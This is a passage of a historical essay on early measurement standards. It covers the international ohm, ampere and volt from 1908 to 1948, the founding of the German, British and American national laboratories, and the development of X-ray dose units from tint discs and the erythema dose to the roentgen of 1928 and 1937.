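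The historian Michael Kershaw, in *The international electrical units* (2007), asks whether these units were a failure in standardisation. Kershaw calls them a major step forward, but notes that they had theoretical and technical flaws, and that countries adopted them inconsistently and soon had to revise them. Kershaw judges the units by whether they were adequate for the engineering, commerce and science of the time.

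The legal units did fail as international law, since the congress wanted uniformity and got six different statutes, but this seems to have done very little harm to commerce. The national volts of the 1900s differed by about a tenth of a percent, far less than the several percent between the units of resistance an engineer could choose from in the 1880s. The Bureau said that such small differences didn't matter commercially. It had some reason to be reassuring, because it was asking people to adjust their instruments, but the lamp figures support its claim. The differences caused more trouble for scientists. When the national laboratories of Germany, Britain, France and the US compared their standard lamps, they had to allow for each country's volt to be sure of passing the same current through the lamps.

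### The repair of 1908

At a conference in Berlin in 1905, delegates agreed that only two electrical units should have independent definitions. Everyone accepted the ohm as one of them, but Silsbee describes the argument over the second as "violent". One side wanted the ampere because the voltameter looked simple. The other side, which included the Bureau of Standards, wanted the volt because laboratories would in practice preserve the unit in standard cells, and defining the volt directly by the cell would save an experimental step. The ampere was chosen.

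Delegates from more than twenty countries confirmed the choice in London in October 1908. They also separated the names of the absolute and legal units, using "ohm" for the absolute unit and "international ohm" for the resistance of the mercury column. The delegates wrote the column's length as 106.300 centimetres and the silver deposit as 0.00111800 grams per second, with the extra zeros to show that these numbers were exact by definition. They defined the "international volt" as the voltage that drove one international ampere through one international ohm, so the three units again satisfied Ohm's law.

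The delegates still could not agree on how to operate a voltameter. They fixed the weight of silver anyway and left the instructions incomplete, which the Bureau considered illogical. They also replaced the Clark cell with the Weston cell, which uses cadmium in place of zinc and varies much less with temperature, and gave it a provisional value of 1.0184 volts. After four national laboratories compared their standards in Washington in 1910, the value became 1.0183, and the new system took effect on January 1, 1911. The Bureau of Standards later calculated how much larger the new volt was than the ones that laboratories had been using:

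| Earlier volt | Increase in 1911 |
|---|---|
| United States, before 1911 | 0.084% |
| Britain, before 1906 | 0.130% |
| Britain, 1906 to 1908 | 0.106% |
| Britain, 1909 to 1910 | 0.010% |
| Germany, before 1911 | 0.032% |

These figures are for volts that laboratories derived from standard cells. The Board of Trade's official voltage instrument still agreed with the international volt to within 0.1 percent.

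The Bureau intended to ask Congress for a new law but corrected the volt without waiting for one. The Act of 1894 defined the volt through the ohm and the ampere, then described it as "practically equivalent" to a fraction of the Clark cell's voltage. The two conflicted, but the Bureau reasoned that this loose wording allowed it to follow the definition and ignore the outdated equivalent without breaking the law.

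### Rayleigh's doubt and the return to absolute units

Rayleigh, by then the senior figure in electrical measurement, presided in London. Just before the vote on the mercury ohm, he told the delegates that he suspected the mercury column was "a fifth wheel to the coach". If absolute measurements were now precise enough to establish the ohm directly, he saw little reason to define another ohm in between. He said he only wished to liberate his conscience, and then put the resolution to the vote.

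The case against him was that absolute measurements were still slow and difficult. Silsbee (1962), in *Systems of Electrical Units*, writes that the conference did not think such measurements could yet reach the accuracy desirable for much engineering work. In 1908, a legal unit that anyone could reproduce was a reasonable answer to that problem.

Experience over the following decades increasingly supported Rayleigh's view. From 1911 to 1947 the national laboratories maintained the ohm with groups of coils and the volt with groups of cells, and kept their units in agreement to about 0.01 percent. Silsbee found that they apparently went back to mercury or silver to adjust a unit only four times, when the standards in Britain, Germany and Russia had drifted. A laboratory in San Francisco that wanted an accurate ohm could post a coil to Washington for testing, which was far cheaper than setting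 up a mercury column.

Physicists had also discovered isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses. Natural silver contains two in nearly equal amounts, about 2 percent apart in mass. If a voltameter deposits one slightly faster than the other, the weight of silver no longer gives the exact current. Scientists who used electrical heating to study energy had to keep correcting for the difference between the international joule and the absolute one, a problem that had also appeared in Joule's experiments.

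An international advisory committee recommended a return to absolute units in 1929. The German representatives had wanted to restore the absolute definitions but apply fixed conversion factors, so that the units in use would stay the same size. In 1933 the American G. A. Campbell proposed making one particular resistor the permanent standard of the ohm. If that resistor drifted, however, the measured value of the permeability of space, which relates electric currents to the forces between them, would appear to drift too. The international bodies rejected both ideas.

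They confirmed the change in 1933 and hoped to make it in 1935, but first the laboratories had to measure how far the international units were from the absolute ones. This took longer than expected, and the date moved to January 1940. Then the war intervened. In October 1946 the International Committee for Weights and Measures fixed the ratios and chose January 1, 1948:

1 mean international ohm = 1.00049 absolute ohms

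1 mean international volt = 1.00034 absolute volts

The column of 106.3 centimetres had therefore been about half a millimetre too long. The change was negligible for electricity customers. In the US, 1,000 old kilowatt-hours became 1,000.165 new ones.

The American law of 1894 treated the absolute and international units as equivalent, so the Bureau could once again change the units without waiting for Congress. Bills to remove the ambiguity reached both houses in 1947 but lapsed when that Congress ended, about a year after the new units came into use.

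## National measurement laboratories and the industries that wanted them

For most of the period from 1911 to 1948, the American volt was, in practice, the average voltage of about twenty glass cells in an oil bath in Washington. Once a month, staff at the Bureau of Standards compared the cells and assumed that the average had not changed. If one cell's voltage drifted from the rest, they removed it. If they found that its voltage had been falling for years, they recalculated the volt as though they had removed the cell when the decline began. Silsbee reports that five of the cells in use in 1947 had been in the group since 1908, and that the Bureau kept two spare groups in other buildings in case of fire.

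The main work of a national measurement laboratory is to keep a country's standards for decades, check other people's instruments against them for a fee, and compare them with the standards of other countries. An international congress cannot do this because it meets only briefly. University physicists could do the experiments, but Carhart (1900), in *The Imperial Physico-Technical Institution in Charlottenburg*, reported the German founders' complaint that teaching left professors too little uninterrupted time for sustained measurement. A buyer and a seller who disagree about a meter also need an answer from someone who works for neither of them. In 1911 NIST, then called the Bureau of Standards, described itself as "a court of highest appeal" in measurement.

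### Fifteen years to found the Reichsanstalt

Germany was the first of the three countries to found such a laboratory. In 1872 Siemens, Helmholtz, the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster and a schoolteacher, Karl Schellbach, asked the Prussian government for an institute to improve telescopes, thermometers and other precision instruments, a purpose that had little to do with electricity. According to the laboratory's successor, PTB (2008), the Prussian Academy of Sciences, which disliked technology, rejected the idea in March 1873. Foerster then found an ally in Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, who saw the military use of good instruments. The education ministry accepted the plan in 1875, but the Prussian parliament delayed funding for a building by seven years.

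By then the electrical industry needed reliable units, which gave the founders a new argument. Siemens warned that contracts worth millions already relied on electrical measures with no legal definition, and expected "great legal insecurity and many lawsuits" (quoted in English in Kind, 1978, *Az elektromos mértékegységek fejlődése a SI rendszerben*).

In July 1883 Siemens also offered Prussia 12,000 square metres of land in Charlottenburg, next to Berlin, if the state would build the institute there and maintain it. In March 1884 he redirected the offer to the German Empire and set its value at half a million marks, in land or money. The deed he signed in November 1885 was for 19,800 square metres.

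The gift made some people suspicious. The Association of German Engineers complained that the institute would mainly serve Siemens's personal interests and that its technical division would work on the wrong problems. The German Society for Mechanics and Optics wrote to Chancellor Bismarck with similar doubts, and Bismarck withheld funding for a time. Siemens's firm stood to gain from settled units, but so did its competitors and customers. The parliament's finance committee approved 160,000 marks for the technical division and nothing for the one that would do basic physics.

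Siemens, Foerster and the crown prince lobbied to restore the physics, and in March 1887 a newly elected parliament voted the money for both divisions. PTB puts the sum at 700,000 marks, while Carhart gives 868,251 marks over three years. The Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (Imperial Physical-Technical Institute) started work that October in borrowed rooms, with Helmholtz as its first president. Its second division did not get its own buildings until 1897. By 1900 the land, buildings and equipment had cost about 4 million marks, or $1 million.

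### Kew and Teddington

Britain already had places that tested instruments. Kew Observatory, outside London, had tested them for fees since the 1850s. *University physicists and the origins of the National Physical Laboratory, 1830–1900* (2021) argues that Kew was in some ways a national physical laboratory before British universities had many physics posts. The Board of Trade had also opened an Electrical Standardizing Laboratory in 1890.

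Physicists wanted something closer to the Reichsanstalt. Douglas Galton called for one in 1895 as president of the British Association, and Rayleigh joined a deputation to the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, a relative by marriage. According to MacTutor's *Teddington, Middlesex*, Rayleigh then chaired the government's inquiry, which reported in favour in July 1898. In July 1899 Richard Glazebrook, who had long been secretary of the British Association's committee on electrical standards, became the new laboratory's first director.

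The resistance in Britain was mostly about the site. The plan was to build at Kew, but public opposition forced a search for another place, according to *National Physical Laboratory* in Grace's Guide. Hansard (1900), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in May a Treasury minister said the laboratory had a grant of £12,000 but no settled site, and that he could not say when it would have one. Late that year Queen Victoria granted the laboratory Bushy House, in Teddington. The alterations cost far more than expected, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Report of the Executive Committee* (1902) records two requests to the Treasury for another £5,000 in total. The Prince of Wales opened the laboratory on March 19, 1902.

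### The American case

American electrical workers and scientists asked Congress for a bureau of standards in 1884. Charles Peirce, who then ran the government's small weights and measures office, wanted only a larger staff for routine checks. He doubted that a government bureau would ever do scientific work of the highest quality. Fifteen years later the office had seven employees, and NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards (1901-10)* reports that it was still sending alternating-current instruments to Germany and England for checking.

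NIST's *Measures for Progress* describes the campaign for a national measurement laboratory that Lyman Gage, the Treasury secretary, and the physicist Samuel Stratton began in 1899. Their best example, an embarrassing one, was that Germany's Reichsanstalt used American-made Weston instruments to measure current and voltage but would not accept the manufacturer's calibration. American makers regularly lost time and money sending instruments to Germany for recalibration, even ones they meant to sell at home, because customers did not know or trust the makers' own standards.

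Arthur Kennelly, a Harvard professor, told Congress that the lack of recognised standards drew a $200 million industry into frequent and costly lawsuits. He was arguing for the bill, and the small differences between national volts can hardly have caused many lawsuits. Other measurements were much worse. Rowland testified that electric light companies had agreed to rate a certain lamp at 2,000 candlepower, though it gave 400 to 500 by British or German standards.

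Scientific societies, railroads and manufacturers endorsed the bill, and the opposition came mainly from congressmen who disliked the cost. Gage asked for $250,000 for a laboratory and $34,900 a year for 21 staff, including $6,000 for the director. The Senate cut eight of the posts and $1,000 from the director's salary. Joseph Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, opposed creating the bureau at all and ridiculed spending so much on a building for 14 men. NIST's *The Founding* adds that some people disliked the federal government imposing standards on industry, though the bill gave the bureau no power to enforce any.

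The bill's sponsor in the House promised that fees would cover most of the expense. The German figures gave little support for this, since the Reichsanstalt earned about 40,000 marks a year from testing and spent about 334,000. Congress still passed the bill on March 3, 1901.

### Seven weeks in Washington

The new laboratories soon found that they disagreed about the voltage of the Weston cell. They calculated it from a known resistance and a current measured with the silver voltameter, so a silver deposit that was too heavy made the calculated voltage too high.

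By March 1909 the results ran from 1.01834 volts in Germany to 1.01879 in France, a difference of about 440 parts per million (ppm). The Bureau of Standards got 1.01837 with a porous cup around the silver anode and 1.01863 with filter paper. The British had tried both and found no difference. Letters and published papers were unlikely to settle this, so Stratton and his colleague Edward Rosa proposed that the experimenters work together in one laboratory.

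Four American societies gave $500 each for travel, and delegates from Germany, Britain and France arrived in April 1910 with their own coils, cells and voltameters. The International Technical Committee's *Report to the International Committee on Electrical Units and Standards* (1912) describes the first test. The delegates connected ten voltameters in series so that the same current passed through all of them, and any difference in the weight of silver deposited would come from the voltameters. Each delegate prepared his own in his laboratory's usual way. In the first run, dark bands appeared on some of the deposits, two other voltameters had accidents, and the committee treated the day as practice.

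Over seven weeks the committee ran 17 series of voltameter experiments, in which filter paper made the deposits about 150 ppm heavier. The British and German ohms differed by only 10 ppm, although the two laboratories had set up their mercury columns independently. The instructions for the mercury ohm were nearly complete, but the committee called those for the voltameter "very inadequate". The difference in agreement probably came partly from the instructions and partly from the chemistry of silver, which is harder to control than a column of mercury.

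The American ohm was within 2 ppm of the German one, but this was weak evidence that either was accurate, because the American ohm was a copy of the German one. The Bureau had bought its early coils in Berlin and had the Reichsanstalt measure them.

The committee took the average of the British and German ohms. It left out the most doubtful voltameter results, including those with filter paper, and set the Weston cell at 1.0183 volts. It could not agree on complete instructions for the voltameter, and no international body ever adopted any. The delegates instead took home coils and cells with newly agreed values, which was enough to give the four countries the same units on January 1, 1911.

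### How the units drifted apart

Keeping the standards the same was harder. The basic weakness of a group of standards is that comparing them with each other can't reveal a drift they all share. Suppose a laboratory's cells lose 82 millionths of their voltage, but the laboratory still assumes that they give 1.0183 volts. Its volt is now too small by the same proportion, and every voltage it measures comes out too high. Coils tend to drift the other way, and if their resistance rises, the laboratory's ohm becomes too large.

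Only outside comparisons can detect this, and for twenty years they were haphazard. American scientists who happened to be crossing the Atlantic often agreed to carry coils and cells. The receiving laboratory measured these standards, preferably over several months, and someone carried them home to be measured again, to check whether the journey had changed them. In 1921 the countries that funded BIPM agreed to extend its work to electrical standards, and BIPM began regular comparisons in 1932.

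Most of the large corrections came around that time:

| Laboratory | Unit | Year | Correction (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | ohm | 1927 | −33 |
| Britain | ohm | 1931 | −30 |
| Germany | volt | 1931 | +82 |
| France | ohm | 1935 | −69.5 |
| France | volt | 1935 | +76 |

The German volt shows how a laboratory could find such an error. By 1931 it had clearly moved away from the British and American volts, but the difference alone could not show which had changed. The Reichsanstalt invited a British and an American physicist, who brought cells and resistors to Berlin and ran silver voltameters with their German colleagues. Results from different types of voltameter still differed, but one type, used in the same way, was repeatable even after many years. Measured with the type that Washington had used in 1912, the American volt was within 10 ppm of its old value. The Reichsanstalt then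 raised its volt. For a customer whose meter depended on the old one, the error in power would have been about 0.016 percent, or 0.16 kilowatt-hours in every 1,000.

Silsbee admits that the American ohm owed much of its apparent steadiness before 1932 to luck. The Bureau used ten coils, and some rose in resistance while others fell. Britain and Germany each used four, and theirs mostly rose.

Two estimates could also agree and both be wrong. In 1946 the British ohm appeared to have fallen 16 ppm relative to the American one since 1939. If each had drifted by half that amount, the American ohm had grown by 8 ppm. BIPM's coils seemed to confirm this, giving a figure of 7.5 ppm on the assumption that their resistance had kept rising at its estimated pre-war rate. But the British laboratory checked its coils against others and found that some had been unstable, and BIPM's coils had probably not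 been rising at all. The laboratories settled on an American increase of 0.9 ppm.

### Whether the laboratory has to come first

Britain and the US put electrical units into law in 1894, five and seven years before they founded their national laboratories. Germany founded its laboratory, the Reichsanstalt, in 1887 and passed its law in 1898. The German law was better because it didn't give the volt a separate, conflicting definition. The Reichsanstalt's experience may have helped, but the drafters also had four more years of other people's measurements to learn from.

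Britain is a weaker example of legal standards preceding a laboratory than the dates suggest, because the Board of Trade's testing laboratory was already four years old and held the coil that the Order named as the standard. The United States is a clearer example. Congress did not authorise even one official to verify electrical standards until 1897. The flaws in the units of 1893 emerged only through work at the new national laboratories, and the Bureau corrected the volt only in 1911. Until then the US managed with a slightly wrong legal volt, and American engineers who needed a reliable ohm could send a coil to Berlin.

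## From reddened skin to the roentgen, 1896 to 1937

Doctors began using X-rays soon after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in late 1895. Unlike telegraph engineers, who could compare one wire with another even without an agreed unit, these doctors had no instrument that measured how much radiation a patient received. They relied on *proxy measures*, which are measurable effects that people use in place of a quantity they cannot yet measure directly. X-rays make some crystals glow, change the colour of others, blacken photographic paper and redden skin, and doctors tried all four.

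A proxy works if a given amount of the effect always means the same amount of the underlying quantity. Robert Kienböck in Vienna provided early evidence that the effects of X-rays might meet this condition. Gleßmer-Junike (2015), in *X-Strahlen, Radiometer und Hauteinheitsdosis*, recounts that in 1900 some doctors still blamed burns on electrical discharges from the tube instead of on the rays. Kienböck exposed rabbits and people to "soft" tubes, whose rays penetrate poorly, and "hard" tubes, whose rays penetrate well. The soft tubes caused inflamed skin and complete hair loss, while the hard tubes caused no hair loss. Kienböck concluded that the rays did the damage and that skin responded to them much as a fluorescent screen or a photographic plate did. Many later proxies relied on that similarity. But the experiment showed that the hardness of the rays mattered as well as the amount, which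 complicated measurement for decades.

### Glowing screens and coloured discs

*Time-Line of the Evolution to the End of the 20th Century* (Mould, 2016) lists the fluorescent screen, which Röntgen used in 1896, as the first measure of X-ray intensity. In 1902 Gaston Contremoulins compared the screen's brightness with an acetylene flame, and in 1907 Hyacinthe Guilleminot replaced the flame with a fixed amount of radium bromide. A screen shows only how strong the beam is at that moment, so the doctor also had to time the treatment and rely on the tube staying steady, which the early gas-filled tubes often didn't. The usual screen material, barium platinocyanide, also changed colour under the rays, which must have made its brightness harder to judge. The method never spread much beyond France.

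The colour change proved more useful than the glow, because it built up over the whole treatment. In 1904 two French doctors, Raymond Sabouraud and Henri Noiré, cut small discs, or pastilles, from such a screen. An unexposed disc was light green, and X-rays turned it yellow and then brownish. Sabouraud and Noiré painted a card with "tint B", the colour a disc reached when a patient's scalp had received enough radiation to lose its hair temporarily without reddening. The doctor put a disc halfway between the tube and the skin and stopped the treatment when the disc matched the card.

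The disc was half as far from the source as the skin, so it received about four times as much radiation. If the disc sat 11 centimetres from the source instead of 10, it would receive 17 percent less radiation, and the doctor would keep the tube on 21 percent longer to reach tint B.

Judging the colour was harder still. Daylight turned the disc back towards green, so users had to keep it under black paper and read it quickly afterwards. Yet they had to read it in daylight, because lamplight changed the look of the card's watercolour paint and the disc's crystals differently. Another French user, Th. Nogier, pointed out that daylight varies. On a foggy winter day, when the light contains little blue, the disc looked darker than it should and the doctor stopped too soon. In summer sunshine the doctor gave too high a dose. Heat slowed the colour change, batches of discs seemed to differ, and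 the manufacturer suspected that the painted card darkened with age.

The German doctor H. E. Schmidt, who defended the discs for years, found that tint B matched the usual skin reddening only with moderately soft rays. For the same tint, softer rays reddened the skin more and harder rays less. Schmidt also compared the discs with Kienböck's strips of photographic paper. By definition, a strip should have read 10 units when a disc reached tint B, but it mostly read 20, 30 or even 50. Doctors also disagreed about what tint B meant, since its inventors intended hair loss without redness, while Schmidt expected some redness.

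Leopold Freund's method of measuring X-rays by the iodine they released from a solution of iodoform also failed. In 1923 Richard Glocker and colleagues showed that the rays only started the reaction, which then continued without them and produced most of the iodine.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory was still calibrating with coloured discs in 1925, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981). The physicist Lauriston Taylor, who wrote it, ran the American X-ray standards programme from 1927.

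### The erythema dose

Doctors had tied most of these scales to the skin's reaction, so many of them used the skin itself to measure dose. The *erythema dose* was the amount of radiation that reddened the skin. The redness could take days or weeks to appear, so a doctor could not watch for it during a treatment. Clinics instead learned from earlier patients how many minutes a given machine needed to deliver this dose.

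In 1920 Ludwig Seitz and Hermann Wintz, at the women's clinic in Erlangen, tried to make skin reddening an exact measure of dose. Their "unit skin dose" was the amount of hard rays that produced redness soon after treatment, a light brown colour after three weeks and a clear tan after six. They varied the patient, the part of the body, the intensity and the hardness one at a time, and concluded that healthy skin differed in its response by only 10 to 15 percent. The dose measured 35 scale divisions on their own ionization instrument, but they admitted that this figure was useless to anyone whose instrument was calibrated differently.

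The unit skin dose quickly became popular, and physicists soon began to check what clinics meant by it. In 1922 Albert Bachem measured the dose at five German clinics with an electroscope. The two Frankfurt clinics gave about 20 and 30 percent less than the one in Bonn, and those in Düsseldorf and Berlin gave about 25 percent more. The largest unit skin dose was therefore about 1.8 times the smallest.

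In a larger survey in 1924, Leonhard Grebe and Heinrich Martius measured 27 machines at 14 institutions with one set of instruments and gave the results in the new German unit of ionization, the R. The clinics' erythema doses ran from 300 to 1,100 R and averaged 580. Studies elsewhere, including in Freiburg and the United States, gave figures from 170 to 1,800 R. Part of this wider spread came from differences in measurement method. Grebe and Martius had left out the radiation that the patient's body scatters back to the skin, and Grebe later estimated that including it would raise their figures by about 80 percent, to between 540 and 1,980 R.

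Grebe and Martius left out scatter for all 14 institutions, so it does not explain the spread among them. They stressed that the differences came from the doctors, not the patients. The erythema dose was too loosely defined as a measurand. If Seitz and Wintz were even roughly right about how little skin varies, most of the nearly fourfold range came from doctors having different reactions in mind.

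In *A Discussion of the Methods Used for Measuring Roentgen-Ray Applied Intensity*, the American radiologist Portmann quoted two definitions of dose then in use. One was the amount of radiation that faintly reddened or bronzed the skin of 80 percent of patients within ten to twenty days. The other was the amount that made the scalp lose its hair in three weeks, or markedly reddened the skin of "a young blonde" in five to seven days. Portmann thought measuring radiation this way was about as sensible as measuring a flame's heat by how brown it makes a steak. The definitions gave different amounts, since hard rays removed hair at about half the intensity that reddened skin, and the softest rays did not remove hair at all. The redness a doctor saw also depended on the patient's age and complexion and on the doctor's own colour vision. Half an erythema dose produced no visible redness, so doctors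 could not use the skin to check a smaller treatment.

The erythema dose had the advantage of describing a harm doctors had to avoid. Portmann accepted that every treatment had to stay within what the skin could tolerate, but wanted that limit expressed in physical units.

### Two units called R

X-rays also knock electrons out of the atoms in air. The resulting charged particles, or ions, let the air conduct electricity, and an instrument can collect them and measure their charge. Ionization in air was still a proxy for what happened in a patient, but physicists could express it in existing electrical units. They chose the *electrostatic unit* of charge, an absolute unit equal to about a third of a billionth of a coulomb.

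Jean Perrin described the principle of a suitable chamber in 1896, and Paul Villard proposed a unit in 1908. Several others followed:

| Proposer | Date | Basis of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Villard | 1908 | One electrostatic unit of charge per cubic centimetre of air |
| Szilard | 1910s | A million million ions |
| Duane | 1914 | An ionization current of one electrostatic unit per cubic centimetre |
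| Krönig and Friedrich | 1918 | Villard's charge, with every ion collected |
| Solomon | 1921 | The ionization that one gram of radium produces in a second |
| Behnken | 1923–24 | Villard's charge, with the air's temperature and pressure fixed |

Szilard's unit shows the risk of basing a unit on a constant still uncertain at the time. He assumed that a trillion ions carry 340 electrostatic units of charge, but the modern value for the charge of an electron gives 480.

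The units based on Villard's idea had almost the same definition, but chambers of different sizes could give very different readings. An electron knocked loose by X-rays creates many more ions as it travels through the air, but in a small chamber it hits the wall before it has created them all. In 1906 August Herweg had used a magnet to bend the electrons' paths so that they stayed longer in the air, which in some conditions more than doubled the ionization. Hermann Holthusen, a radiologist, showed the same effect more simply by changing the chamber's width while keeping the beam the same. Villard's definition had not mentioned this effect. Walter Friedrich's unit also left out the air's temperature and pressure, which determine how many atoms a cubic centimetre contains.

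Hermann Behnken, of Germany's Reichsanstalt, wrote a definition that dealt with both problems, and the German Roentgen Society adopted it in 1924 under the name "Röntgen", or R. But Iser Solomon, a radiologist in Paris, had already given the same name and letter to the unit based on radium. Few scientific journals had crossed the border since the war, and Behnken later wrote that almost nobody in Germany had known of Solomon's proposal.

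One German R equaled about 2.25 French R, though the ratio changed with the hardness of the rays. A French skin dose of 1,350 R, for example, would be 600 R in German units. A German doctor who took the French figure at face value would give 2.25 times the intended dose, more than any clinic in the 1924 survey used. Using the same name for both units was therefore more dangerous than the small differences between national volts had been.

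### The committee that met every three years

The first International Congress of Radiology met in London in July 1925 and spent its opening scientific session on units. The physicist William Bragg proposed that physicists define a unit, X-ray specialists design the apparatus that embodied it, and hospitals find out how doses in that unit related to the results of treatment. The French radiologist Antoine Béclère said that doctors mainly needed to be able to reproduce a treatment, and doubted that physicists could ever tell them how much energy each living cell absorbed.

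The congress left the decision to an international committee and asked six British physicists to organize it, which kept the job away from the French and Germans who had rival units. The committee became the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU), which dates its conception to London in 1925 and its official beginning to the second congress, in Stockholm in 1928. There the members agreed on a unit, the roentgen, with a lowercase r as its symbol.

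The committee was not well designed for inventing anything. *History of the International Commission on Radiological Units and Measurements (ICRU)* (Taylor, 1958) explains that each country could send a physicist and a radiologist. With about fifty countries at each congress, the committee could have had a hundred members, but no more than 41 ever came to a meeting. About three-quarters were mainly radiologists. The honorary chairmen usually knew little or nothing about the field, and nobody kept formal minutes. Eight or ten people did most of the work, but many countries wanted a say, which led to "an enormous amount of useless discussion".

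The committee could still agree within three years because others had already done most of the work. Its 1928 definition was almost word for word the German one of 1924, except that it specified air at 0 °C instead of 18 °C. Air is about 7 percent denser at the lower temperature, so less radiation was needed to produce the same charge in the same volume, and the new unit was about 6 percent smaller. The 600 R that Grebe and Martius had proposed as a standard erythema dose became about 640 r.

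Most of the 33 years since Röntgen's discovery had therefore passed before the committee existed. Villard had published the essential idea twenty years earlier, so the delay had other causes. In the first years, doctors did more of the measuring than physicists, and they preferred a coloured disc to a delicate electrical instrument. X-ray tubes were also erratic until William Coolidge, at General Electric, developed a stable and much more powerful one in 1912 and 1913. Physicists then had to learn how walls, stray electrons and lost ions distorted their readings, and the First World War interrupted that work and cut off access to journals. The new tubes also made the problem more urgent, because doctors used them heavily during the war, often without adequate protection, and hundreds of doctors and technicians were injured or killed. By the end of the war, the profession feared that it might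 have to give up X-rays.

### The definition of 1928

One roentgen was the amount of X-rays that produced one electrostatic unit of charge in a cubic centimetre of air. The definition also specified the measurement conditions, each of which removed a known source of disagreement.

The first condition is that "the secondary electrons are fully utilized", meaning that each electron the X-rays knock out of the air must use up its energy making ions in air before it reaches anything solid. The second is that the chamber must avoid the "wall effect", in which X-rays knock electrons out of the chamber walls and these produce extra ions. The size of the effect depends on the wall material, and makers were using aluminium, horn, ivory, graphite and paper.

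The air had to be at 0 °C and a pressure of 76 centimetres of mercury, at which a cubic centimetre has a mass of 0.001293 grams. A laboratory could measure at another temperature and correct the reading by calculation. At 20 °C a cubic centimetre contains about 7 percent less air than at 0 °C, so the uncorrected reading is about 7 percent low.

Finally, the charge had to be measured at "saturation current". Ions of opposite charge attract each other, and some recombine before they reach the electrodes. Raising the voltage pulls them apart faster, until the current stops rising because the chamber is collecting practically all of them. This was difficult in practice. Behnken's first standard chamber contained air at up to six times normal pressure, which kept the electrons' paths short and the apparatus small, but also packed the ions closer together, so more of them recombined. Behnken had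 not allowed for this, and the chamber read up to 15 percent low.

A free-air chamber meets these conditions without compressing the air. The X-rays enter through a small opening in a lead plate and pass between two parallel metal plates without touching either. These two plates are far enough apart for the electrons to stop in the air between them. A voltage pulls the ions to the plates, and a meter measures the charge that reaches a central section of one plate. The sections on either side are kept at the same voltage as the central one, which keeps the electric field straight at its edges.

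The volume of air is the area of the opening multiplied by the length of the central section. The beam widens after it passes the opening, but it weakens in the same proportion, so the calculation still holds. Electrons carry some ionization out of the ends of this volume, but electrons from the neighbouring air bring in roughly as much.

Suppose the opening is half a square centimetre and the central section is 10 centimetres long, giving a volume of 5 cubic centimetres. At 0 °C and normal pressure, a beam of 30 r a minute, or 0.5 r a second, produces 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 electrostatic units of charge a second, a current of about 0.8 billionths of an ampere. The same beam would deliver the standard erythema dose of 640 r in just over 21 minutes.

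The committee did not prescribe a design for the chamber. Portmann thought this wise because the experienced laboratories already knew which details mattered. But he expected that the next congress would have to choose a design to reassure doubtful doctors.

### Carrying the standards across the Atlantic

Portmann also wrote that laboratories with different chambers had agreed "within very narrow limits of experimental error" before 1928. According to Taylor, however, Behnken's chamber had read up to 15 percent low, and William Duane's at Harvard, the first American standard, had read 10 to 15 percent low because of its design. Both accounts could be true if the chambers read low by similar amounts.

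The Bureau of Standards in Washington had no X-ray standard of its own when Taylor arrived in 1927, aged 25. He expected to study X-ray spectra under Franklin Hunt, but Hunt left within a week, and the head of the section left about two weeks later (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, *Lauriston Taylor*, 2025). Taylor had to build a measurement programme in a poorly equipped laboratory, in a subject he hardly knew.

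Behnken made the first international comparison in 1928 with a portable thimble chamber, a small closed chamber that could carry a value from one laboratory to another but could not establish the roentgen by itself. He also repaired some American apparatus, and Gleßmer-Junike credits those repairs with removing the remaining disagreement between German and American figures for the erythema dose.

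In 1931 Taylor took a portable primary standard to Europe, which allowed a stronger test because a primary standard measures the roentgen directly. In June he and Walter Binks compared the American and British standards at the National Physical Laboratory. Taylor's history gives no percentages for either comparison. According to that history, the two comparisons led to the first substantial agreement on the basic characteristics a standard chamber should have. This agreement came three years after the roentgen was defined.

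The committee also became more effective. From 1931 it included representatives of the national laboratories, and in 1934 it assigned the preparatory work to six people, who had to circulate their report at least six months before each congress. That year it also recommended that a recognized laboratory periodically check the calibration of doctors' instruments, an early form of the calibration chain that now connects a mammography clinic to NIST.

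### From a device to a quantity

Taylor later called the original roentgen "more a definition of a device than a physical quantity". Its conditions on walls, saturation and the full use of electrons all apply to an ionization chamber. A definition of a quantity should describe what happens in the air, regardless of the instrument used to measure it. The legal ampere of 1908 had a similar weakness because it depended on the silver a current deposited in a voltameter.

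The size of free-air chambers became a practical problem as X-ray machines grew more powerful. By 1937 the machines had reached a million volts, and electrons with that much energy can travel more than three metres through air. A chamber at normal pressure would have to be as large as a room to stop them all. Radium's gamma rays, which are like very high-energy X-rays, posed the same difficulty, and the 1928 definition did not cover them.

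At Chicago in 1937, the committee redefined the roentgen to cover both X-rays and gamma rays. One roentgen was now the amount of either radiation for which the electrons released from 0.001293 grams of air produce, in air, ions carrying one electrostatic unit of charge of either sign, counting the positive ions or the negative ones but not both. That is the mass of the cubic centimetre of air in the old definition, so the unit stayed the same size. The new definition did not mention a chamber, and it distinguished the air that releases the electrons from the air where they produce ions, which can be metres away.

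Writing the definition in terms of mass also makes it easy to convert to modern units. One electrostatic unit is 3.336 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulombs, and 0.001293 grams is 1.293 × 10⁻⁶ kilograms, so

1 R = 3.336 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 1.293 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ coulombs per kilogram

This quantity, the ionization that X-rays or gamma rays produce in air, is now called *exposure*, and the modern symbol for the roentgen is a capital R. At about 33.97 joules for each coulomb released in air, the energy is

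2.58 × 10⁻⁴ × 33.97 ≈ 0.0088 joules per kilogram, or 0.0088 gray in air

The standard erythema dose of 640 r is about 5.6 gray in air, and the American limit for television sets, 0.5 milliroentgens an hour, is about 4.4 millionths of a gray an hour. Modern laboratories also allow for the small part of the electrons' energy that turns back into X-rays (Burns 2003, *Comparison of the NIST and BIPM Medium-Energy X-Ray Air-Kerma Measurements*).

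The 1937 definition introduced a new confusion by calling the roentgen a unit of "quantity or dose". The roentgen measured ionization in air, and Taylor objected that this was neither the amount of radiation in the beam nor what most people would understand by a dose. The inconsistency troubled the committee until 1953, when it adopted the rad, a unit for the energy that radiation deposits in any material.

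## From exposure to absorbed, equivalent and effective dose

By 1937 the roentgen was a sound unit, but it measured the effect of X-rays and gamma rays on air, and doctors needed to know how radiation affects people. The difference had hardly mattered in 1928, because air and soft tissue have similar effective atomic numbers. At the X-ray energies used then, equal exposures in roentgens had roughly equal biological effects, according to ICRU's *Radiation Quantities and Units* (1962).

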